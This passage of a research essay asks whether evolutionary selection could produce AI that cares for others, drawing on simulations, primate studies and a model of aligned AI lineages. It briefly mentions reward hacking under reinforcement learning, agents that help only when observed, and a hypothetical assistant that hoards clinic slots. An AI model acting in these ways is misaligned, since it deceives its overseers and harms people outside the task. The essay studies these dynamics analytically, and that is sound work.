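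It is less clear how much of this motive the researchers built in. They scored the shared reward network on the welfare of the whole group, which is a large step towards asking for concern about the group. They also gave every agent perfect knowledge of what the others had earned. They did not change the other players' needs to see whether the agents would find a new way to help, so it is unknown whether these agents cared about anything beyond other players' apples.

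### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

A care drive produced by selection would need some way to turn another agent's trouble into a reason to act. Yoshida and Man studied what that requires, but they trained their agents by reinforcement learning instead of evolving them. Their work therefore shows what such a motive has to contain, but not how selection could produce it.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) begins with two agents modeled on monkeys in neighboring cages. Only one of them, the "Possessor", can reach food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the other, the "Partner". Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance per step of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The simulation stops when either agent has been low for ten steps. The Possessor earns reward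 by reducing its "drive", a quantity that is small when its own energy is high and large when it is low.

The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One responded only to its own energy. Another could also see the Partner's energy but had no stake in it. In a third version, the Possessor could not see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive counted towards its own at half weight:

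$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The last version had both the information and the coupling.

Possessors without the coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy. With the coupling, both agents stayed fed for long periods. A coupled Possessor that could not see the Partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while one that could see it passed food mostly when that energy was low. The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds where agents had to carry the food. In one of these, a coupled agent would fetch food for a partner that had become too weak to move.

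In these experiments, the Possessor could read the Partner's energy directly, which no AI system can do with a person. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) replaced this with something like a facial expression, a set of five numbers generated from each agent's internal state in the same way. The Possessor learned how its own expressions matched its own energy, then used this to read the Partner's expressions. In a world where the Possessor had to carry the food, coupled pairs survived for over 2,000 steps on average, compared with about 350 for pairs in which the Possessor could read the Partner but was not coupled to it. This method relies on the two agents having the same kind of body, so an AI system could learn little about what a human face means from its own states.

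In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves a theorem that covers the simplest of these failures. If neither a learner's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to the recipient, relabeling harmful outcomes as harmless does not change what it learns. Yoshida and Man's experiments show that changing the inputs alone may not be enough. In Balogh's own solution, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network which actions are acceptable and the system blocks the rest, so its care comes from training and a built-in veto.

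The coupled agents are better candidates for having a care drive than any of the evolved ones. They have an internal motive that depends on the recipient's condition, and they adjust their help to that condition when they can see it. However, the designers wrote in the motive and chose its strength. The motive is also to reduce a number inside the agent, so in the version with expressions, a Partner that looked well fed would satisfy the Possessor even if the Partner had not eaten.

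*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) cites the coupling result as support for a more ambitious idea. The paper argues that agents with bodies that can break down and die could come to care for others without being told to. Such an agent does best in the long run by keeping many options open, and other agents can widen or close off those options. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore protect the others it depends on. As it learns to predict reliable partners almost as well as its own body, it may begin to treat them as part of itself.

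The early steps of this argument lead only to helping for a payoff, which would stop if the agent no longer needed anyone. The next step, to treating others as part of oneself, is a conjecture. The coupling experiments don't support it, because the designers supplied the coupling. They don't refute it either, because depending on the Partner gave the Possessor almost no reason to help. The simulation ended if the Partner went hungry for too long, but the Possessor was rewarded for changes in its drive, and these gains and losses roughly cancel out over time, so it had little to gain from a longer life.

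Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation of an agent and its pet, in which the agent's only aim is to keep its future actions as varied as possible. The agent gives up some of its own freedom so that the pet can move about, but only when the states it represents include the pet's. A designer again decides which states to include.

The strength of the coupling did not evolve in this work. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that if it could evolve, with random partners and copying based on individual success, agents that gave away food because of the coupling would leave fewer copies than agents without it, and the coupling would fade.

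### Evolutionary methods for language models

These agents are tiny compared with the language models behind today's AI assistants. Until recently, most researchers thought that evolution could not work on networks with billions of weights, because there were too many directions in which to search. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could. They start from an existing model and make a number of copies, each with small random changes to all of its weights. Every copy attempts the task and gets a score. The researchers then move the original model's weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

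$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\varepsilon_n$ is the random change to copy $n$, $Z_n$ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per round, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

The researchers tested the evolutionary method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The method raised the share of puzzles solved by a model with three billion weights from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%. Another task trained models to give short answers. Reinforcement learning tended to produce models that scored well while behaving badly, unless the researchers added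 a penalty. The evolutionary method didn't have this problem. This difference would matter for any attempt to evolve care, because a score for care would be easy to game, but one task about short answers is weak evidence.

This method is more like ordinary training than evolution, though it has a noisier way of working out which way to adjust the model. After each round, it blends the altered copies into a single model and discards them, so they never compete over generations or start lineages of their own.

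Later work reduced the computation this method needs. Randomly changing a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights normally takes nearly 17 million random numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a shortcut called EGGROLL that builds each change from two lists of 4,096 numbers, with little loss in performance. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this size, under simplifying assumptions, the shortcut adds about 0.1% to the random error. They also introduced a version that tests each random change once instead of twice. Given the same computing time, this version did better than the original in 11 of 14 training settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and was never significantly worse.

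Selection can also act on the text that instructs a model, leaving its weights unchanged. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) evolved lists of written rules, or constitutions, for six language-model agents that gather materials on a small grid. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Another copy of the language model proposes changes to the rules, and the best lists are kept and changed again. The score rewards finished work and survival and subtracts points for conflict. After 30 rounds, the evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for a constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest.

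The whole improvement came from productivity. Under both sets of rules, two of the six agents survived and none fought. Evolution produced efficient working instructions, such as delivering materials immediately, but did not make the agents any better at looking after each other.

In a follow-up, *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) came close to running the test in which the recipients' needs change. They evolved rules for a game in which players put tokens into a shared pool that grows by half before everyone gets an equal share. The evolved rules were to contribute everything and punish those who held back. When the researchers changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, agents with these rules kept contributing, although this now made the group poorer, and they scored worse than agents with no rules. The rules therefore produced helpful behavior only while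 the game stayed the same, whereas an agent that cared about the others would have stopped contributing.

None of these projects set out to evolve care, and nobody appears to have done so in a language model. Balogh reports that when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on his maternal proposal had begun, he replied, "Not really." Some researchers have written a concern for others into language-model agents and observed how it fares under selection. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents with different moral outlooks compete to survive. Selfish agents did badly in every setting, while agents that cared about everyone, or about those who cooperated, survived most reliably. Because the researchers wrote these outlooks themselves, the results are evidence about which dispositions last, but not about how one could arise.

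The agents in that study could benefit from one another's help. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studied the case where the recipients are humans who can offer nothing in return. The simulation has 100 language-model agents that run farms, trade crops to make beer, and decide how much of the beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In the simplest version, every agent starts with a written rule to give humans at least half. Each round, 40 farms close, and the farms that have invested most are the most likely to take them over and pass on their rules. The agents also revise their rules every round based on recent results, so selection is not the only cause of change. After 80 rounds, the share going to humans had fallen to about 6%. Rules against trading with selfish farms delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

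## How care spreads beyond one recipient, and what stops it

In Chassang's simulation, humans had nothing to offer the farms, and the farms that gave them beer lost out. Selection doesn't always keep care so narrow. Marmosets feed infants that are not their own, and people give blood to patients they will never meet. Biologists have several explanations for how selection could widen care, and each also predicts where the widening should stop.

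### Shared child-rearing

In most primate species, a mother gets little help with her infant. Marmosets, tamarins and humans are exceptions, because fathers, older siblings and other members of the group also carry and feed the young. Biologists call this cooperative breeding, and Hrdy and Burkart hypothesize that it made our ancestors generous. A helper who waits for an infant to beg is much less useful than one who looks for chances to help, so selection should favor giving without being asked.

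Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested this by giving the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. A treat sat on a board outside the enclosure, and the board slid out of reach unless somebody held its handle. The handle was too far from the treat for one participant to hold it and eat, so whoever held it could only feed others. The researchers first made sure the participants understood the apparatus, then counted how often somebody delivered food to the group.

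A group of lion tamarins delivered food in almost every trial of their last session, while lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two. The amount of care a species' young get from individuals other than their mothers predicted these differences best, far better than brain size, cooperative hunting or strong bonds between adults. Larger-brained species were, if anything, slightly less generous, so intelligence alone doesn't seem to widen care. The children fitted the pattern of the other primates.

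This result also bears on the self-domestication hypothesis, which attributes kindness to selection against aggression. Burkart and colleagues measured each group's tolerance by offering 35 treats one at a time and seeing how evenly the animals divided them. More tolerant species delivered somewhat more food to each other, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for shared child care. For anyone selecting for broadly caring AI, this is a reason to give agents dependents to look after rather than only weeding out the aggressive ones. But the evidence is thin. The comparison covers only 15 species, 11 of them represented by a single group, and it can't rule out that already generous species found it easier to start sharing child care.

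Hamilton's rule can explain why shared care evolves, since helpers mostly look after relatives. But animals identify relatives by cues such as living in the same group. Burkart and colleagues point out that when an unrelated animal joins a group of cooperative breeders, it often behaves just like the related helpers. Human foragers lived with in-laws and other couples as well as blood relatives. According to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, adults in such bands could not have survived without extensive sharing. A motive to help everyone in the band would therefore have been little disadvantage to the helper.

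Burkart and colleagues think this was enough for small groups in which everyone knew each other, but that large, anonymous societies needed something more.

### Reputation

Helping can also spread among unrelated individuals if helpers get help in return. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that help comes from the same partner. With indirect reciprocity, it comes from someone else who saw or heard about the good deed.

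Researchers usually study this with the donor game. One player can pay a cost $c$ to give another player a larger benefit $b$, and then the players change partners. Suppose most players help everyone except those they know to have refused help in the past, and let $q$ be the chance that a player knows its partner's record. A player who helps pays $c$ when it is the donor and receives $b$ when it is the recipient. A player who never helps pays nothing, but receives $b$ only from donors who don't know its record. Helping therefore does better if

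$$b - c > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad qb > c$$

This is Hamilton's rule with knowledge of the partner's record in place of relatedness. If the recipient gains five times what the donor loses, donors need to know the record of more than one partner in five. That is easy in a village, but strangers in a city would need something like a ratings system. The nineteen patients who lost their slots at the clinic never learned that an assistant had taken those slots, so $q$ was zero for them.

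Whether care spreads also depends on how observers judge what they see. An observer who counts every refusal to help as bad will damage the reputations of people who refuse to help known cheats, even though those refusals keep cheats in check. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 language models to judge 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help. Almost all of the models approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing, but they disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations.

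To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated populations of 100 players who copy strategies that earn more. Everyone in a population judged others by the same rule, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Under all four rules below, helping a good person counts as good and refusing to help one counts as bad.

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation with public reputations |
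|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. But the figures in the table are for players who all agree about everyone's reputation. When players held private opinions, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about whether the donor did well to help, so one disagreement leads to others. Cooperation held up much better under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's record.

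Reputation can extend help to any number of strangers, as long as they share reliable records. However, selection through reputation favors being seen to help. An agent that helped only when watched would have the same reputation as one that always helped, and would give up less.

### Selecting whole groups

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs may favor hens that do well at their cage-mates' expense, and their daughters may harm their cage-mates too. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected families instead, housing hens with the same father in one cage and then keeping or rejecting the whole family. In this line, annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

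This kind of selection, which acts through differences in success between groups, is called group selection. It can favor helpers even if they leave fewer offspring than non-helpers in every group. Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Everyone leaves 10 offspring plus 0.2 more for each helper in the group, but helpers leave 2 fewer because they help. In the first group, helpers leave 24 offspring each and the others leave 26. In the second, helpers leave 12 and the others 14. The share of helpers falls in both groups, to about 79% and 18%. But the first group produces so many more offspring that helpers rise from 50% to 57% of the combined population.

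This can continue only if groups keep differing from each other. If all the offspring mix and then form large groups at random, every group will be about 57% helpers, and from then on the share of helpers can only fall. Small groups differ more by chance. When half of a population are helpers, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being all helpers, while a group of 64 has a chance of about 1 in 18 quintillion. Muir didn't have to rely on chance, because he caged hens with their families, so hens in the same cage shared many genes. Kin selection explains his result equally well, as it does for the robots that shared food with their clones.

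Lower mortality doesn't prove that the hens became kinder. They may have become hardier or pecked each other less, and neither requires concern for a cage-mate. The breeding program also selected for egg production as well as survival, as Craig and Muir (1996) note in a companion paper. And the benefits were limited to cage-mates. Families competed to breed, but a hen never met the birds in other cages, so how she would have treated them made no difference to selection.

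### Altruism that evolves together with hostility

Human groups meet, and sometimes they fight. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) built a model in which altruism can spread because groups fight.

Each individual in their simulation carries two genes. One determines whether it contributes to a public good, a benefit that everyone in the group shares, including those who contributed nothing. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the 26 members of its group split equally, so it gets back less than 0.001. The other gene determines whether the individual is tolerant of other groups or hostile to them (parochial).

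In each generation, every group meets another group. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant member gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026 in total, while parochial members gain nothing. Both altruism and parochialism therefore leave the individual worse off, and selection within a group works against both.

Meetings are more likely to turn hostile when the groups have more parochial members. A hostile meeting is less likely to become a war when the groups are evenly matched, because both prefer to avoid a damaging battle. Only individuals that are both altruistic and parochial will fight, since tolerant altruists aren't hostile to the other group and selfish parochials won't risk their lives. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, a hostile meeting has a 20% chance of becoming a war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If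 the stronger side wins, it also kills some of the remaining losers (half of them in this example) and replaces them with its own offspring.

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 such groups, with a quarter of all individuals moving to a random group each generation. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of individuals were altruistic and about 15% were parochial. Only 4% were both, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of individuals had each trait, two-thirds had both, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from one state to the other in fewer than 200 generations.

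The amount of killing in the warlike state was plausible. About 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation, less than a third of the researchers' estimate for early humans. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer, because both make groups more alike.

In this model, neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread without the other, because tolerant altruists won no wars and selfish parochials started hostilities but didn't fight. People who want AI to care about society want something like the tolerant altruist, which helps its own group and deals peacefully with outsiders, but that type was rare in both states.

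How worrying this is depends on an assumption Choi and Bowles made to isolate the effect of war. They fixed the size of every group, so a group of altruists left no more offspring than any other group unless it conquered another group. Muir's families spread without conquest, because a breeder selected them for survival and eggs. So the model supports only the narrower conclusion that selection between groups produces hostility if groups win by defeating each other. AI companies can compete in either way. An assistant can win customers by serving them well, or by getting them good deals at the expense of people who use a rival's assistant, and only the second would reward hostility to outsiders.

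The evidence from real people is mixed. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible, although people could still learn both traits together from their culture. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* lists shared child care and cooperative foraging as rival explanations for human cooperation.

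In five studies with 1,121 participants, Böhm and colleagues measured how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and separately between a member of their own group and an outsider. As the model assumes, German football fans and American party supporters were more willing to pay to help their own side at the other side's expense if they were generous to insiders, and also if they favored insiders over outsiders.

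But in four of the five studies, people who were more generous to their own group also treated insiders and outsiders more equally. The most common combination, found in 43% of all measurements, was being generous and treating the two groups alike. It resembles the type that is rare in Choi and Bowles's simulation. The exception was a study of the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who live with deadly cross-border raids. Generosity and favoritism were unrelated in that study, and 100 of the 111 participants mildly favored their own group over a hostile one. Those living near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom than those further inland, but no more biased against the hostile group. So conflict may increase altruism without narrowing its scope, though people choosing where to live could also explain the difference.

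### AI assistants in a crowd

AI assistants can harm outsiders without being hostile to them. An assistant that reserves twenty slots at a clinic gives its user more times to choose from, but if every patient's assistant does this, many patients can't get an appointment. Would people keep using an assistant that showed restraint while others did not?

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users facing this kind of choice. They first asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half the instructions were "Collective", asking for an altruistic or prosocial strategy, for example, and half were "Selfish". The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a short program that could play the game.

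Each user had one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, users played in random groups, either all of size 4 or all of size 64. A game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. Then each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and the more the other had earned, the more likely they were to copy the other's model and attitude. Occasionally a user switched at random. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations and ran each version 100 times.

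One of the games was about a public good. In each round, a player either keeps a token worth 1 or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the $n$ players. If $m$ players contribute, each player's payoff is

$$\pi = \frac{2m}{n} + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it kept its token}\\ 0 & \text{if it contributed}\end{cases}$$

In a group of any size, each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only $2/n$ from their own token. In a group of 4, that is 0.50, so the contributor loses 0.50 and the other three players gain 1.50 between them. In a group of 64, it is only 0.03, so the contributor loses 0.97, almost twice as much, and the others gain 1.97 between them.

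In the second game, every player receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that can regrow but can disappear permanently if they take too much. The table shows the share of Collective users at the end of the simulations and the group's welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

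| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, 65% means that players earned an average of 1.65 per round. In groups of 64 they earned 1.04, hardly more than if nobody had contributed. Collective users did badly in the disaster game even in small groups, partly because their strategies contributed too much. Once half the group has contributed, further contributions achieve nothing, and a Selfish player who keeps its token earns more.

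A likely reason that Collective users survived better in small groups is that one player's contributions there have more influence on what the others do in later rounds. Willis and colleagues think the reason is group selection, in which some groups of four happen to contain only Collective players and earn so much that others copy them. But this luck can't be the main reason. When they had users play 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out the luck, the Collective shares in groups of four hardly changed, at 40%, 19% and 54%.

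Selection was also weak in these simulations, since a user with the highest possible earnings still had a 27% chance of copying one with the lowest. Without selection, about half the users would have been Collective, so 40% is already a decline. With selection four times stronger, the Collective share in groups of four fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the shared-resource game, although it rose from 18% to 24% in the disaster game. In the first two games, small groups therefore mainly slowed the loss of Collective users rather than preventing it.

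Yet welfare in the shared-resource game rose to 94% under stronger selection, even though few users were still Collective. Most had switched to Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and Gemini's Selfish strategies happened to harvest sustainably in small groups. An instruction to be selfish can therefore lead to good outcomes if restraint brings higher returns and the model's strategies reflect this.

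The researchers in this experiment supplied both attitudes, and selection only changed how many users had each one, so no new drive evolved. The models stayed the same, as did whatever dispositions their training had given them. Those dispositions can differ a lot between models. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) studied 225 language-model agents choosing where to live in a simulated city, with no selection. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek models tended to choose what was best for the whole city, even when it left them worse off. Agents running on o1-mini or o3-mini mostly looked after themselves, but became more altruistic when they could read and post on a shared message board. All of the agents had instructions to consider both their own interests and the city's, so their altruism was not entirely spontaneous.

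Willis and colleagues' games may even overstate how well outsiders would fare. Everyone affected by a strategy was also a player, so any harm reduced some user's earnings and could influence which strategy that user copied. Harm to a patient at the clinic who has no assistant would not influence copying in this way.

### Why pairs cooperate more easily than crowds

Experiments with pairs of language models have been more encouraging. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play the donor game over many generations, with the more successful agents passing on their strategies. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the ranking may not apply to their successors.

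It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from selection. New agents did not copy the survivors' strategies exactly, because the language model wrote new ones after being shown them. A model that tends to write cooperative strategies could make each generation more cooperative even if cooperators left no more copies than other agents. To separate this effect, called mutation bias, from selection, one could choose the survivors at random and see whether cooperation still increased.

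Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, giving 12 combinations of model and prompt. For each combination, a population of 12 agents started with four of each attitude, and more successful attitudes spread until only one was left. Across 500 runs, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two, in one case by only four runs.

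These cooperative majorities were often narrow and depended on favorable conditions. When each move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations. When moves could go wrong and eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results, and leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains it. The method can't be the whole explanation, because Willis and colleagues used the same selection method for groups of 4 and of 64 and got very different results. The games seem to account for much of the difference.

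In a pair, each player can respond directly to what the other does. Zúñiga Bolívar's games lasted 1,000 rounds. Players earned 3 per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5. Suppose your partner cooperates at first and then copies your previous move. You will earn 3,000 if you always cooperate, but only 1,004 if you always defect (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999). A purely selfish player should therefore cooperate, at least until near the end.

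This kind of response works much less well in a large group. Suppose you play a public goods game with 63 others who contribute as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round. If you keep your token, nobody reacts, and you gain 0.97 in every round. The others could follow a stricter rule and stop contributing as soon as anyone holds back. You would then no longer benefit from free-riding, but a single selfish player would make everyone else stop contributing. Even if 90% of the population followed the strict rule, only about one in 850 random groups of 64 would consist entirely of people who follow it.

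About two in three groups of four would contain only players who followed the rule. A player who broke it in one of these groups would gain 0.50 once and then lose 1 in every remaining round. Gemini's Collective strategies for the public goods game were close to this strict rule when the researchers tested them in groups of four.

Anonymity makes the problem worse. If players in a large group knew who had held back, they could refuse to deal with that player and keep cooperating with everyone else. The players in Willis and colleagues' study knew only the total, so they could punish a free rider only by ceasing to contribute, which hurt all the others too. The same is true of many resources that assistants might use on people's behalf. Clinic staff may see appointments fill up without knowing which patients' assistants are hoarding them.

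Willis and colleagues suggest giving assistants reputations, ways to communicate, or limits on what they can do. People could also reward assistants that behave well, if they can tell which ones do. An advantage of limits is that they don't depend on the assistant's motives. If the clinic let each patient hold only one slot, the other nineteen would stay open even if no assistant cared about the people who needed them.

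## A model of when selection favours AI that benefits humans

Unlike the humans in Chassang's simulation, real people have something to offer AI systems, which need electricity, chips and repairs. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler expected machines to "treat us kindly" because they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people also depend on hens, and many of Muir's hens died within a year.

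Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model Butler's guess mathematically and work out when selection would make it come true. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) had asked for such a model after the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued, without one, that selection would probably favor AIs. Lo and Zhao conclude that AI's dependence on humans can lead selection to favor AI that helps them, but only if people reserve their support for the systems that help.

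### Lineages that fail together

The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each cycle, an instance takes one of two actions. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more copies. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, leaving less for copying. "Aligned" describes only what the instance does. Each lineage has an inherited aligned share $f$, the probability that any one of its instances is aligned.

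Most cycles are normal, but with probability $p$ a cycle brings a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, the number of copies an instance leaves depends on how far it is restored. Human restoration adds $h_H$ copies for each instance that receives it, and the lineage's ability to repair itself adds $h_A$ copies for every instance. In normal cycles, people can also reward an instance, which adds a fraction $B$ of the $m$ copies that a self-directed instance would otherwise leave.

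People make mistakes about whom to support. They restore or reward an aligned instance with probability $s$, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. If $s$ is 1, all their support goes to aligned instances. If it is 1/2, they support both kinds equally. An instance therefore leaves the following number of copies on average:

| | Shock | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
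| Aligned | $s h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 - c + sB)$ |
| Self-directed | $(1-s) h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 + (1-s)B)$ |

### Why a mixture does best

Without rewards, aligned instances leave fewer copies in every normal cycle, and 98 cycles out of 100 might be normal. Selection can still favour them because shocks hit all members of a lineage at once.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, illustrates this with a simpler case. The environment rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and a copy that chooses the wrong action leaves no offspring. A lineage whose copies all pursue the task dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% behave well, even though a copy following this mixture succeeds only 68% of the time.

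Biologists call this bet-hedging. A lineage's size after many generations is the product of its growth in each one, so a single disastrous generation can cancel a long run of good ones. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) had already used this framework to study how selection shapes decisions.

The same reasoning applies to AI lineages. Suppose people target perfectly, give no rewards in normal cycles, and are the only source of restoration. A shock then multiplies a lineage by $f h_H$, and a normal cycle multiplies it by $m(1-cf)$. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

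$$p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-cf) + \text{terms that do not depend on } f$$

This is highest at $f = p/c$, if $p < c$. If one cycle in 50 brings a shock and helping costs a tenth of an instance's earnings, the best share of aligned instances is 0.02/0.10, or one in five. After 100 cycles with two shocks, a lineage with this share will be almost 170 times as large as one in which every instance helps, and a lineage in which no instance helps will have died out.

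### The theorem

Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 gives the aligned share that selection favors, $f^*$, for any targeting accuracy, reward and capacity for self-repair. The theorem uses a targeting coefficient, $r = 2s - 1$, which measures how much more likely people are to support an aligned instance than a self-directed one.

If people support instances at random, $r$ is zero and so is $f^*$. If people do better than chance and $rB \geq c$, selection favors full alignment, $f^* = 1$. In between, when targeting is better than chance but the reward doesn't cover the cost,

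$$f^* = \underbrace{p\,\frac{1+(1-s)B}{c-rB}}_{\text{hedge}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{r}}_{\text{leakage}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}}_{\text{substitution}}$$

A result below 0 means that selection favors no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment.

The hedge term is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are more common and falls when helping is more burdensome. Leakage is the loss caused when people restore self-directed instances by mistake, which protects instances that haven't helped them. Substitution is the loss caused by self-repair, since a lineage that can restore itself needs people less.

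The condition $rB \geq c$ resembles Hamilton's rule, with the targeting coefficient in place of relatedness, but $B$ is what the helper gets back, whereas Hamilton's $b$ is what the recipient gains. Neither the condition nor the rest of the formula for $f^*$ includes how much good an AI system does for people. In this respect the condition is closer to the one for reputation.

### A worked example

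As before, a shock comes in one cycle out of 50 ($p = 0.02$) and the cost is a tenth of earnings ($c = 0.1$). The table shows how the aligned share varies with conditions.

| Targeting accuracy $s$ | Self-repair relative to human restoration $h_A/h_H$ | Reward $B$ | Aligned share $f^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
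| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1 |

With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the hedge is worth 0.20. If people target correctly nine times in ten, leakage lowers that value by 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, to 0.08. Adding self-repair at a tenth of human capacity lowers it by another 0.12, making it negative.

At an accuracy of 0.9, selection stops favoring alignment once a lineage can do only about 6% as much for itself as people can do for it. Even at perfect accuracy, the limit is about 20%. With no self-repair, people still need to be right more than 85.5% of the time for selection to favor alignment.

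Rewards in normal cycles work much better than rescue after shocks. With a reward of 12.5%, aligned instances receive an average of 11.25%, and self-directed ones receive 1.25%. The difference equals the 10% that aligned instances give up by helping, so selection favours full alignment no matter how rare shocks are or how well the lineage repairs itself. In this example, a reward of about 10.5% is enough, because aligned instances also do better after shocks.

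### Help for everyone gives no lineage an edge

The case in which people support instances at random matters most for care that reaches all of society. Suppose one lineage spends a tenth of its earnings making people healthier and richer, which lets them run more data centres. If these data centres are open to every lineage, its rivals get the same benefit without paying for it. Lo and Zhao prove that selection then favours no alignment at all, however large the benefit.

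When a restrained assistant leaves appointments free at the clinic, patients who use a rival's assistant may take them. The restraint will spread only if somebody notices it and favours the assistant's lineage in response. For example, a health service could refuse to deal with assistants that hoard appointments.

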